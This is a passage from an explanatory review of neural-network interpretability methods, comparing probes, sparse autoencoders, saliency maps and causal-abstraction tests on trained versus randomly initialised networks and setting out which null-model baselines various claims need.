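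An invented example has 1,000 labels of four kinds, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The first block takes 200 bits, or 2 bits per label. A probe on a trained network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 500, so the remaining blocks take 61 and 37 bits, for a total of 298. A probe on an untrained network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 500, so its remaining blocks take 400 and 37 bits, for a total of 637. Both probes reach 0.95, but the untrained network's code is more than twice as long.

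Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and more precise weights take more bits. Results with both codes show that accuracy can be misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the control task (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent), yet with the online code the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000.

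They then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. The table shows accuracy in the first layer, with the online code length in brackets, in thousands of bits. Dependency labels name the grammatical relation between two words, constituent labels name the type of a phrase, and semantic roles identify who did what to whom.

| Property | Word vectors alone | Random layers | Trained layers |
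|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Dependency labels | 80.9% (175) | 90.3% (106) | 94.0% (74) |
| Constituent labels | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| Semantic roles | 81.1% (381) | 84.4% (365) | 91.9% (212) |

For parts of speech, the random layers are only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained ones, but their code is 53 percent longer. The accuracy gap looks small partly because both accuracies are near the maximum. The random layers still make almost twice as many errors (4.3 percent against 2.2). Code length is the better measure, though, because it doesn't depend much on the choice of probe. When Voita and Titov compared the real and control tasks on the word vectors with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

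Trained layers save bits over word vectors. Random layers provide 62 percent of that saving for parts of speech and 68 percent for dependency labels, but only 12 percent for constituents and 9 percent for semantic roles.

### Can a network add information to its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the search for linguistic information in a network is confused from the start. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a property such as the part of speech of one of its words, and $R$ the network's activity. The information that $R$ carries about $T$ is the reduction in uncertainty,

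$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

where $H$ is measured in bits. The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on $S$ can increase its information about $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If the network never gives two sentences the same activity, one can in principle work back from the activity to the sentence, which means that nothing is lost either. The two quantities are then equal. BERT's activity contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language, not about BERT.

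The same argument applies to random weights. Except in unlucky draws of the weights, an untrained network also produces different activity for different sentences, so a perfect probe would extract the same information from it and the increment would be zero for every property. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes, arguing that the most accurate probe is the best one if the aim is to estimate information. They see no reason to penalize memorization, which they consider part of knowing a language.

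An alternative to control tasks is to measure how much information a network's activity gives about a label beyond what the word alone gives. One study used this method to compare BERT with fastText, which has one learned vector per word, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about dependency labels in all eleven languages, but more about parts of speech in only five. The largest gain for dependency labels was in English, at about 12 percent of the total uncertainty. FastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty per label and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

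For parts of speech in Turkish, BERT was 0.13 bits worse than fastText. In theory this is impossible, because the word can be recovered from BERT's activity. Pimentel and colleagues explain that real probes learn from limited data and cannot always find information that is present. This leads to the main objection to their argument, which they raise themselves, that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. They had found no rigorous definition of ease and called for one.

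The reply is a good one, because a network's later layers are also limited in what they can compute. A layer that uses whether "love" is a noun cannot run an arbitrarily complex calculation on the raw sentence, so it helps if earlier layers have already put the answer in a simple form. Description length is one way to measure this, since it takes into account how hard the probe is to learn. The claim about learning then becomes that training made a property easier to extract, and a fair test is to apply the same restricted probe to an untrained network.

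### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three properties. The first was sentiment, on which no layer of BERT did significantly better than its random copies. This is more surprising because the experiment used only 1,000 film reviews, and untrained networks had done worst in Zhang and Bowman's study when the probe had few examples. But sentiment may be easy to predict from a network with random weights. The probes read BERT's activity averaged over all the words of a review. Even with random word vectors, that average preserves some trace of which words occurred, and a review that contains "awful" is usually negative.

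The part-of-speech experiment fitted probes to single words in 500 sentences from news text. Trained BERT beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by a wide margin and did best in its middle layers. Only those middle layers were significantly better than 100 copies with random weights, and the differences were much smaller. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but the paper attributes much of it to the token vectors, whose content is still present after they pass through random layers.

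The third experiment tested claims that language models learn a map of the world. The researchers averaged the activity of Pythia-160m (a model with 160 million parameters) over the tokens of each place name, then fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, the token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance (an $R^2$ of 0.45). For the baseline, the researchers randomized the transformer blocks 100 times but kept the trained token vectors, and $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above this baseline.

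That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is. The standard deviation measures the spread among the random copies, which all share the same token vectors. Their scores probably differ little, so even a small improvement can amount to many standard deviations. The paper describes the improvement as slight. What the blocks learned is reliably detectable, but much of the map is already in the token vectors.

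### What trained token vectors contribute

A network without any training would score differently from the 0.38 baseline, which uses token vectors that Pythia learned from text. Those vectors may reflect, for example, that "Lyon" and "Marseille" occur in similar contexts. With random token vectors, the probe could use only tokens that several names share, such as "San" or "ville".

Randomizing all the weights tests whether the model learned the property at all, while keeping the trained token vectors tests whether the blocks above them learned anything further. A model could therefore score only slightly above the second baseline and still have learned a great deal about geography, because the comparison only shows whether that knowledge is in the token vectors or in the blocks above. Conneau and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov all kept trained word vectors, so their "untrained"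 scores include some learning. The BERT experiments on sentiment and parts of speech reinitialized all the weights.

Zhang and Bowman compared random and trained word vectors using different amounts of probe training data. With all the data, the probe identified parts of speech almost as accurately from random vectors as from trained ones (90.2 percent against 90.6), because it had enough examples to memorize each word. With 1 percent of the data, random vectors scored about 79 percent and trained ones up to 89.7 percent. Trained vectors place similar words close together, so the probe can generalize to words it has rarely or never seen.

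### Drug-likeness in an untrained molecule model

In one chemistry study, an untrained network matched a trained one almost exactly. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. Training rewarded it for molecules that scored high on drug-likeness, a standard measure based on properties such as size and polarity. They fitted linear probes for eleven properties to the network's activity on 32,054 molecules, then repeated the analysis with the same architecture and random weights.

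| Property | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness ($R^2$) | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| Largest gain from training (flexibility, $R^2$) | – | +0.036 |

Probes read molecular size slightly better from the untrained network than from the trained one. Training specifically rewarded drug-likeness but didn't make that property easier to read. The study used only one set of random weights, so it can't show how much the untrained score varies, though testing more sets is unlikely to make a difference of 0.005 important.

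The other controls had not revealed the problem. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels performed at chance, which ruled out memorization. A S and colleagues also fitted the probe to ordinary chemical descriptors, such as atom counts and lists of molecular fragments, without any network. These reached 0.612 for drug-likeness, more than the trained network. But when the test molecules had core structures that did not occur in the fitting data, the descriptors fell to 0.568 and the network came out ahead by 0.019. Without the untrained baseline, that lead could have passed for learned chemistry. (The researchers did not run the untrained network on this harder split.)

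Training clearly changed the network, since only the trained version can produce high-scoring molecules. A S and colleagues conclude that such probes can't detect what it learned. All eleven properties follow from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input, whereas its task is to choose the next reaction. A probe that predicts which reaction leads to a better molecule might show a much larger increment.

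### Board positions in Othello and chess

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a property that is not linearly readable from the tokens would make a useful contrast, and board games provide one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer GPT on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which placing a disc flips lines of the opponent's discs. The network, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the untrained version.

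The researchers fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. With a probe that had one hidden layer, the error fell from 25.4 percent in the best untrained layer to 1.7 percent in the best trained one. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47 percent, so the untrained network does much better than that, but there is a simple explanation. A square is occupied if it was one of the four filled at the start or if its name appears in the list of moves. A probe that detected which squares were occupied and picked their colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47 percent that hold a disc, or about 24 percent of all squares. The untrained network does slightly worse than that, so there is no sign that it represents colour.

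Colour is much harder because a disc can flip many times. Whether a move flips it depends on the other discs in the line, whose colours depend on earlier moves, so no fixed sum over the moves gives the disc's colour.

With a linear probe, the increment was much smaller, with the error falling only from 26.7 percent to 20.4 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the labels were the problem. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which reverses after every move, and a linear probe can't undo the reversal. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network was 99.6 percent accurate. A small increment can therefore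 mean that the researcher chose the wrong version of the property, and an untrained baseline can't reveal this.

Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37 percent accuracy for their untrained network, while Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71 to 73 percent on theirs. The two studies use different labels, but a well-fitted probe should at least match the 53 percent accuracy of always answering "empty". The lower figure probably reflects a poor fit, so the higher one is the safer baseline. The gain from training is large with either baseline.

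Chess gives a similar result. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used linear probes to identify the piece on each square and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a type's pieces that the probe finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. Probes on two trained models scored between 0.97 and 0.998 for every type of piece. Probes on untrained models scored between 0.47 and 0.68 for pieces and about 0.82 for blank squares. The score for blank squares is less impressive than it looks, because if 60 percent of squares were blank, always answering "blank" would give an F1 of 0.75.

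### Why random weights do well on some properties

Probes can read a property from an untrained network when it depends mainly on which elements the input contains, or on a small neighbourhood that recurs often enough for the probe to memorize. A molecule's size, for example, depends on which atoms it has, and common words occur thousands of times in the probe's data, mostly with the same part of speech. Probes fail when the effect of one element depends on many others, as with a move in Othello. Othello positions after the opening also rarely repeat, so the probe can memorize little.

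Most grammatical properties lie between these extremes. Zhang and Bowman also probed for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. Choosing each word's most frequent label was right 71.6 percent of the time, while probes scored 85.4 percent on the untrained LSTM and 93.1 percent on the best trained one. This gap of 7.7 points is more than twice the gap for parts of speech. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe trained to identify which other word each word attaches to scored 79.9 percent on the untrained LSTM and 89.7 percent on ELMo's first layer, a gap of 9.8 points, compared with 0.9 points for parts of speech.

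## Sparse autoencoders, saliency maps and causal tests on random networks

Probes test for a property that researchers have chosen in advance, but methods that look for whatever features or mechanisms a network has can also produce convincing results on random networks. The first well-known demonstration of this used saliency maps, which colour each pixel of a photograph by how much it affects a network's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the bright pixels should mark the evidence for that label.

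In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained classifiers and recomputed their saliency maps. A map that reflects what a network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. But saliency maps can still look plausible on randomized networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes in its review of such failures. Adebayo and colleagues compared some of these maps to the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. A map that traces a dog's outline looks like a good explanation because a person would point to the same outline.

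### Sparse autoencoders on randomized Pythia models

Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. Leaving out constant terms, their SAE turns a layer's activity $x$ into features $z$ and back again:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when each feature is active, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature. The dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has units.

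The team trained separate SAEs on many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each on activity from 100 million tokens of text. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Initialization | random, as before training | random, as before training |
| Fully re-randomized | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained mean and variance |
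| Partly re-randomized | trained | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | new random vector at every occurrence | trained |

An SAE has too many features for people to check, so Heap and colleagues used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The model read the passages in which a feature was most active and wrote a description of the feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

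In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the overlap with the trained model's scores, described earlier, held for all three kinds of randomization. The team got similar results with an easier-to-grasp task, in which Llama only had to pick out the passages that contained an active token. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activity also failed to separate the randomized versions clearly from the trained one. In the smallest models, the randomized versions did score lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. (The re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the initialization did, perhaps because they keep the size of its weights.)

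The auto-interpretability score isn't very sensitive to the quality of the SAE either. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried an SAE with a dictionary only twice as wide as the layer and four features active at a time. It reconstructed the layer's activity much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its features got similar scores.

Some published examples show how a random network can score well. One feature from the model at initialization is most active on the word "trainers". The three passages that activate it most are about tennis club staff, medical training simulators and running shoes. Anyone told that the feature marks that word could predict its activity in these passages, even though the feature doesn't distinguish between the word's meanings. In the trained model, by contrast, one feature is active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about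 economic development.

### Token entropy

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activity, in its top passages, that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that is active only on the token "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly across eight tokens has 3 bits.

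Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the randomized models and did not rise in the same way. So a trained network's features become less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

High entropy is not enough by itself, because the noise control also had it in every layer. Its features were active on a mixture of tokens that no description could capture. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model differed in having some features with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score. In the randomized versions, features that covered more tokens usually had worse scores.

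A better way to compare an SAE with an untrained baseline would therefore be to count how many features pass both tests in each. The count would still need some care, because a feature that groups "trainer", "Trainer" and "trainers" has fairly high entropy but represents nothing more abstract than a word. Heap and colleagues describe their entropy analysis as preliminary.

### Sparse inputs and random layers

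It isn't obvious why the activity of a random network should break down into sparse features at all. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on a toy model. Suppose that a long list of underlying features $z$, nearly all of them zero, produces the input:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise},$$

where $D$ squeezes the features into fewer dimensions than there are features. Researchers call this superposition. A random layer without its nonlinearity multiplies the input by some matrix $W$, which gives

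$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}.$$

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may be able to find the new directions just as it would have found the old ones.

A language model with random token vectors is an extreme case. Before the first layer, $D$ is the table of token vectors, and $z$ has a 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The sparsest description of this input has one feature per token, and random layers can pass on much of that structure. This would produce features like the one that responds to "trainers".

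It could also help explain the effect of model size. The SAE for the largest Pythia model has 262,144 features, about five per vocabulary token, while the one for the smallest has 32,768, fewer than one per token. The smaller SAE therefore has to combine tokens, and in a random network the combinations would be arbitrary. But the good scores of the very small SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model suggest that the number of features is not the whole explanation.

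The other explanation is that random layers create sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated structured data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer ReLU network. Before this step, an SAE could describe the structured data far more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through the network.

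If random layers can make even noise look sparse, then a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that the input had any structure. The noise control kept the trained weights, so it cannot show how much this happens in a language model. Feeding fresh noise into a model with random weights would test this directly. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

### Feature searches that random networks fail

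Other studies found a clear difference between trained and random networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) reported that auto-interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer language models. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which randomized models scored lower when they were small.

In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and refers to one concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single move in a game's move list stands for it. A feature that only detects one move therefore reveals little about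 the board, just as random networks revealed little about the colours of discs in Othello.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, used no autoencoder. They took 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, with a list of words for each. They fed each word to the model on its own and recorded only whether each unit's activity was positive or negative. If a unit is positive for a share $p_c$ of the concept's words and a share $p_v$ of the remaining vocabulary, its score is

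$$\frac{1 + |p_c - p_v|}{2}.$$

A concept counts as found if its best unit scores at least 0.75. In the trained models, the search found all 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 168 of 171 in Mistral 7B. With random weights, it found 0, 0 and 11 of 175. A second search, starting from single tokens instead of a list of concepts, found one feature across the three random models, which grouped tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The study used only one random draw per model, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

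The researchers attribute Mistral's 11 concepts to similarity among its token vectors, but random token vectors don't encode similarity of meaning. A more likely cause is Mistral's smaller vocabulary, which includes fewer of the words on each list as single tokens. A unit that is positive for half of the vocabulary reaches 0.75 only if it has the same sign for every word on the list. This would almost never happen by chance with 50 words, but with 10 words it would happen for one unit in 512, or about eight of the 4,096 units in each Mistral layer.

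These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. A feature that recognizes only one token can get a high auto-interpretability score, and random weights preserve token identity. Nalagatla and colleagues searched for a property shared by different words for the same concept, which would occur in a random network only by chance. The chess study also tested for structure that no single token provides.

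In the search by Nalagatla and colleagues, the trained token vectors of Gemma and Qwen 3.5 4B alone were enough to find all 175 concepts, without running the network. The search therefore does not show that a model's layers learned the concepts. A model with trained token vectors and random layers might also have passed.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Two studies from 2026 used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. This tests whether training the SAE was worthwhile, not what the language model learned.

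*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. Probes that could use five features did only 3 to 8 percent worse with the frozen versions. In another version, the decoder could change only slightly from its random starting point. When the researchers replaced the language model's activity with this SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as it did with a fully trained SAE's reconstruction, and sometimes better.

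*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) is more favourable to trained SAEs. It compared a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a random SAE that had about the same number of active features, and the random one did much worse on all six benchmarks. The two studies probably differ because the first study's baselines still had a trained encoder or decoder, which could adapt to the random part. But even the fully random SAE scored 0.744 and 0.745 on two probing benchmarks, so without the comparison it could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful SAE.

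The same study also shuffled the trained SAE's decoder, pairing each feature with another feature's direction. The auto-interpretability score and both probing scores stayed essentially unchanged, because they depend only on when a feature is active. Scores on the other three benchmarks, which test the effects of editing features, dropped sharply. A high auto-interpretability score is therefore no evidence that a feature's direction is right, and researchers use that direction when they try to change a model's behaviour.

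### How a random network can appear to run an algorithm

Finding a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does with a method called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm that the network might be running, then check whether changing the network's activity has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a simple language task. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

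To test the algorithm, the researchers run the network on this sentence and on a second one in which the giver is the first person named. In the network's activity on the first sentence, they then replace the part that supposedly stores the variable with the corresponding part from the second. The swap succeeds if the network then outputs "Kristi", as the algorithm would. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that succeed.

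Nobody knows in advance where the network stores the variable. Researchers therefore fit an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activity so that the variable has its own set of coordinates. The activity after the swap is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_{\text{variable}},\ \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

Researchers adjust the map $\phi$ until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible, then test it on new sentences. $\phi$ is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but Sutter and colleagues also allowed it to be an invertible neural network.

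With such a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 percent at all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although they could not do the task. A small untrained network also reached over 80 percent on a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs were equal.

The map $\phi$ itself accounts for this result. A random network represents every sentence differently, so $\phi$ can be trained to identify the giver from the network's activity. The inverse map can then produce whatever activity leads the rest of the network to output the right name. The fitting used a million swaps, and in at least one case the error stayed level for thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped.

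### What the theorem requires

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect alignment map always exists under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
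5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm that solves the same task can then be aligned with the network, even if the network works in a completely different way. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Only countably many activity patterns can arise from the inputs and swaps, but uncountably many patterns lead to each answer, so the map can always assign each case to an unused pattern.

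The fifth condition excludes random networks, so the result for them is experimental, although the researchers proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1 if rounding is ignored. The fifth condition is necessary because applying $\phi$ and then $\phi^{-1}$ without a swap changes nothing. A network that gives wrong answers will still give them, so it cannot fully match the algorithm. The experiments counted only answers after a swap, which is how a random network could score 100 percent. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside its swap accuracy makes this kind of false positive easy to spot.

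The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. On the task with pairs, one proposed algorithm copied the first input into its variable. Even with the flexible map and a trained network, its accuracy stayed near 50 percent, about what guessing gives. The map could fit 1,000 examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

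Random and trained networks gave different results in another test. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names used in fitting the map. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test sentences, no map worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The random network had no property that applied to givers in general, so the map had to rely on the particular names it was fitted on.

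### What a linear map restores

The test can fail again if the map is linear. On the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training began. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. On the task with pairs, linear maps also showed that two of the proposed variables became harder to manipulate in the third layer. This difference didn't show up with flexible maps, which worked almost perfectly in every layer.

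Requiring the map to be linear reduces the problem but does not remove it. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods scored above chance on random models. A linear test therefore still needs an untrained baseline that uses the same kind of map, fitted on the same amount of data. Restricting the map to linear functions is much like limiting the capacity of a probe, and the researchers say they have no formal argument that linear maps are the right choice.

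A linear map would miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information this way. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although some linear features need several dimensions. Using only linear maps therefore seems to miss little in language models so far, but this evidence is limited because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

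Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes exhaustive searches of toy networks that turned up many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. One reason is that a network can contain several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation based on one pathway can pass a causal test while leaving out the others.

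## Which baselines a claim needs

To support a claim that a network learned a humanlike concept, researchers should show that it outperforms at least three baselines: shuffled labels, simple features of the stimuli, and several untrained networks. Each is a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed property. A trained network can outperform one baseline but not another.

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested REVE, a network pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp). Zare fitted probes to the network's activity and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For detecting seizures in 23 children, the pretrained network scored 0.793 and the same architecture with random weights scored 0.691, so pretraining helped. But a classifier based on conventional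 signal features scored 0.739, and the 95 percent confidence interval for REVE's lead over it ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points. On a second task, telling healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, conventional features beat all five pretrained networks, and in a separate test REVE scored higher with random weights (0.667) than with pretrained ones (0.570).

### Eight null models

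The table runs roughly from the null models that remove most to those that remove least.

| Null model | What it removes | Shows whether | Doesn't show whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between stimuli and human data | the match exceeds chance | a simple property of the stimuli explains it |
| Simple stimulus features | The network | the match needs more than those features | architecture or training supplies the rest |
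| Token vectors alone | All the layers above them | the layers add anything | the vectors themselves hold learned information |
| Standard random initialization | Everything learned | training raised the score | the content of the training data mattered |
| Random weights at the trained scale | The learned pattern of the weights, but not their size | the size of the weights is enough | training raised the score from where it began |
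| One block reinitialized | What that block learned | the score depends on that block | the block learned nothing, if the score holds up |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The later part of training | the match appeared early or late | a skill learned at the same time caused it |
| Same network trained on unrelated data | The relevant content of the training data | the match needs that content | a particular part of the content matters |

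Shuffled labels are necessary because some measures are above zero even for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the CKA between two unrelated representations rises with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. If all units vary independently and by the same amount, two unrelated layers of 768 units have a CKA of about 0.43 on 1,000 stimuli. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they corrected for the CKA that shuffled data produce.

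The shuffling has to preserve any grouping in the data. If neighbouring sentences come from the same passage, for instance, researchers should reassign whole passages. Even then, a probe can easily beat shuffled labels by detecting something other than the concept being studied. Using the activity of any of the five networks, Zare's probes identified which of two datasets a recording came from with perfect accuracy, which fell to chance when she shuffled the labels. The datasets did differ, but the difference could have been in the equipment.

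Simple features belong in the same regression as the network, because two separate scores don't show how much the network and the features overlap. This baseline covers only the features researchers think to include, so a network that beats brightness and contrast might still lose to a measure nobody tried.

In Pythia, the trained token vectors alone were enough for a rough map of the world. To attribute a result to the layers above them, researchers should therefore compare the full model with its trained token vectors alone and with those vectors passed through random layers.

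A network with standard random initialization is the untrained baseline in the strict sense, and it is the only one of the eight baselines that measures everything training adds. The best choice is the weights saved at the start of the actual training run. If those are unavailable, researchers should copy the developers' initialization recipe exactly, since details such as layer-normalization gains determined whether untrained GPT-2 could predict brain responses at all.

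Training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern, and size affects how activity grows from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues therefore also drew random weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. If a network with these weights scores as high as the trained one, the learned pattern adds nothing to that score. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much training raised the score, because no training run starts from these weights.

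Results from reinitializing one block are the hardest to interpret. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset single layers of trained image classifiers, either to their initial weights from before training or to fresh random weights. In a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, fresh weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, while the initial weights greatly reduced it only in the first layer. Since the initial weights were also random, the later layers had evidently adapted to the particular weights they started with. A drop in accuracy after inserting fresh weights may therefore reflect a mismatch between layers rather than lost knowledge.

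Resetting one block at a time can also make a block look less important than it is. In ResNet-152, a deep network whose connections let each block's input bypass the block, resetting one block to its saved weights raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54 to only 8.74 percent on average. In the shallower ResNet-50, the error on the harder ImageNet task rose from 34.74 to 38.54 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues reset all the seemingly unimportant layers at once, performance suffered. Researchers should therefore reset blocks in groups as well as singly.

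Checkpoints from partway through training show when a match develops. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should ask why a behaviour developed instead of only describing the finished model. They cite evidence that a smooth curve of average error can hide sudden gains in individual skills. A humanlike match could appear just as suddenly, and comparing only the first and last weights wouldn't reveal the sudden change. But a network learns many things at once, so timing alone can't identify the cause, as the brain scores of the Pythia models showed.

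Training the same network on unrelated data is the most specific control, because it keeps the side effects of training, such as larger weights and activity that varies along fewer directions. In Parra's experiment, the advantage of training on English over training on computer code had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.060 on the 243 sentences. However, the unrelated data usually has something in common with the original data. About 6 percent of his C functions still contained English comments, and names and text strings made up 23 percent of the characters in his Python files. Any English learned from these would raise the code models' scores, so the true advantage of English may be slightly larger.

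### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Null models it needs |
|---|---|
| A concept can be read from the activity | Shuffled labels |
| The model arranges things as people do | Shuffled labels, also within broad categories; simple features |
| The model learned the concept | Those for the readout or arrangement claim; simple features; about 20 untrained networks |
| The layers learned it, not only the token vectors | Trained token vectors alone, and with random layers |
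| One block is responsible | That block reinitialized, alone and with others |
| Learning language produced the match | Untrained networks; the same network trained on unrelated data |
| SAE features are learned concepts | SAEs trained on random networks, at the initial and the trained scale |
| Single units respond to a concept | The same search in untrained networks, and in randomly rotated activity |
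| The network runs a certain algorithm | The same alignment map, fitted to untrained networks |
| Architecture supplies humanlike structure | Simple features; other untrained architectures of the same width |
| A model's answers agree with people's | Word co-occurrence vectors; labels shuffled within categories |

The last row has no untrained network because an untrained language model can't answer questions, so beating it proves little. The untrained network is the system under study only in the architecture row. There, the network needs its own baselines, and the most informative are untrained networks with other designs.

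SAE features can be easy to describe even when the SAE is not fully trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse when researchers used its features to control the mechanism that picks the right name in sentences about who gave something to whom. For claims about what features do, the comparison with the null model should therefore include an intervention.

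### A test with 20 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a simple test for any of these null models. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network, which gives a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, and on $B$ null models. They then count the null scores that are at least as high:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

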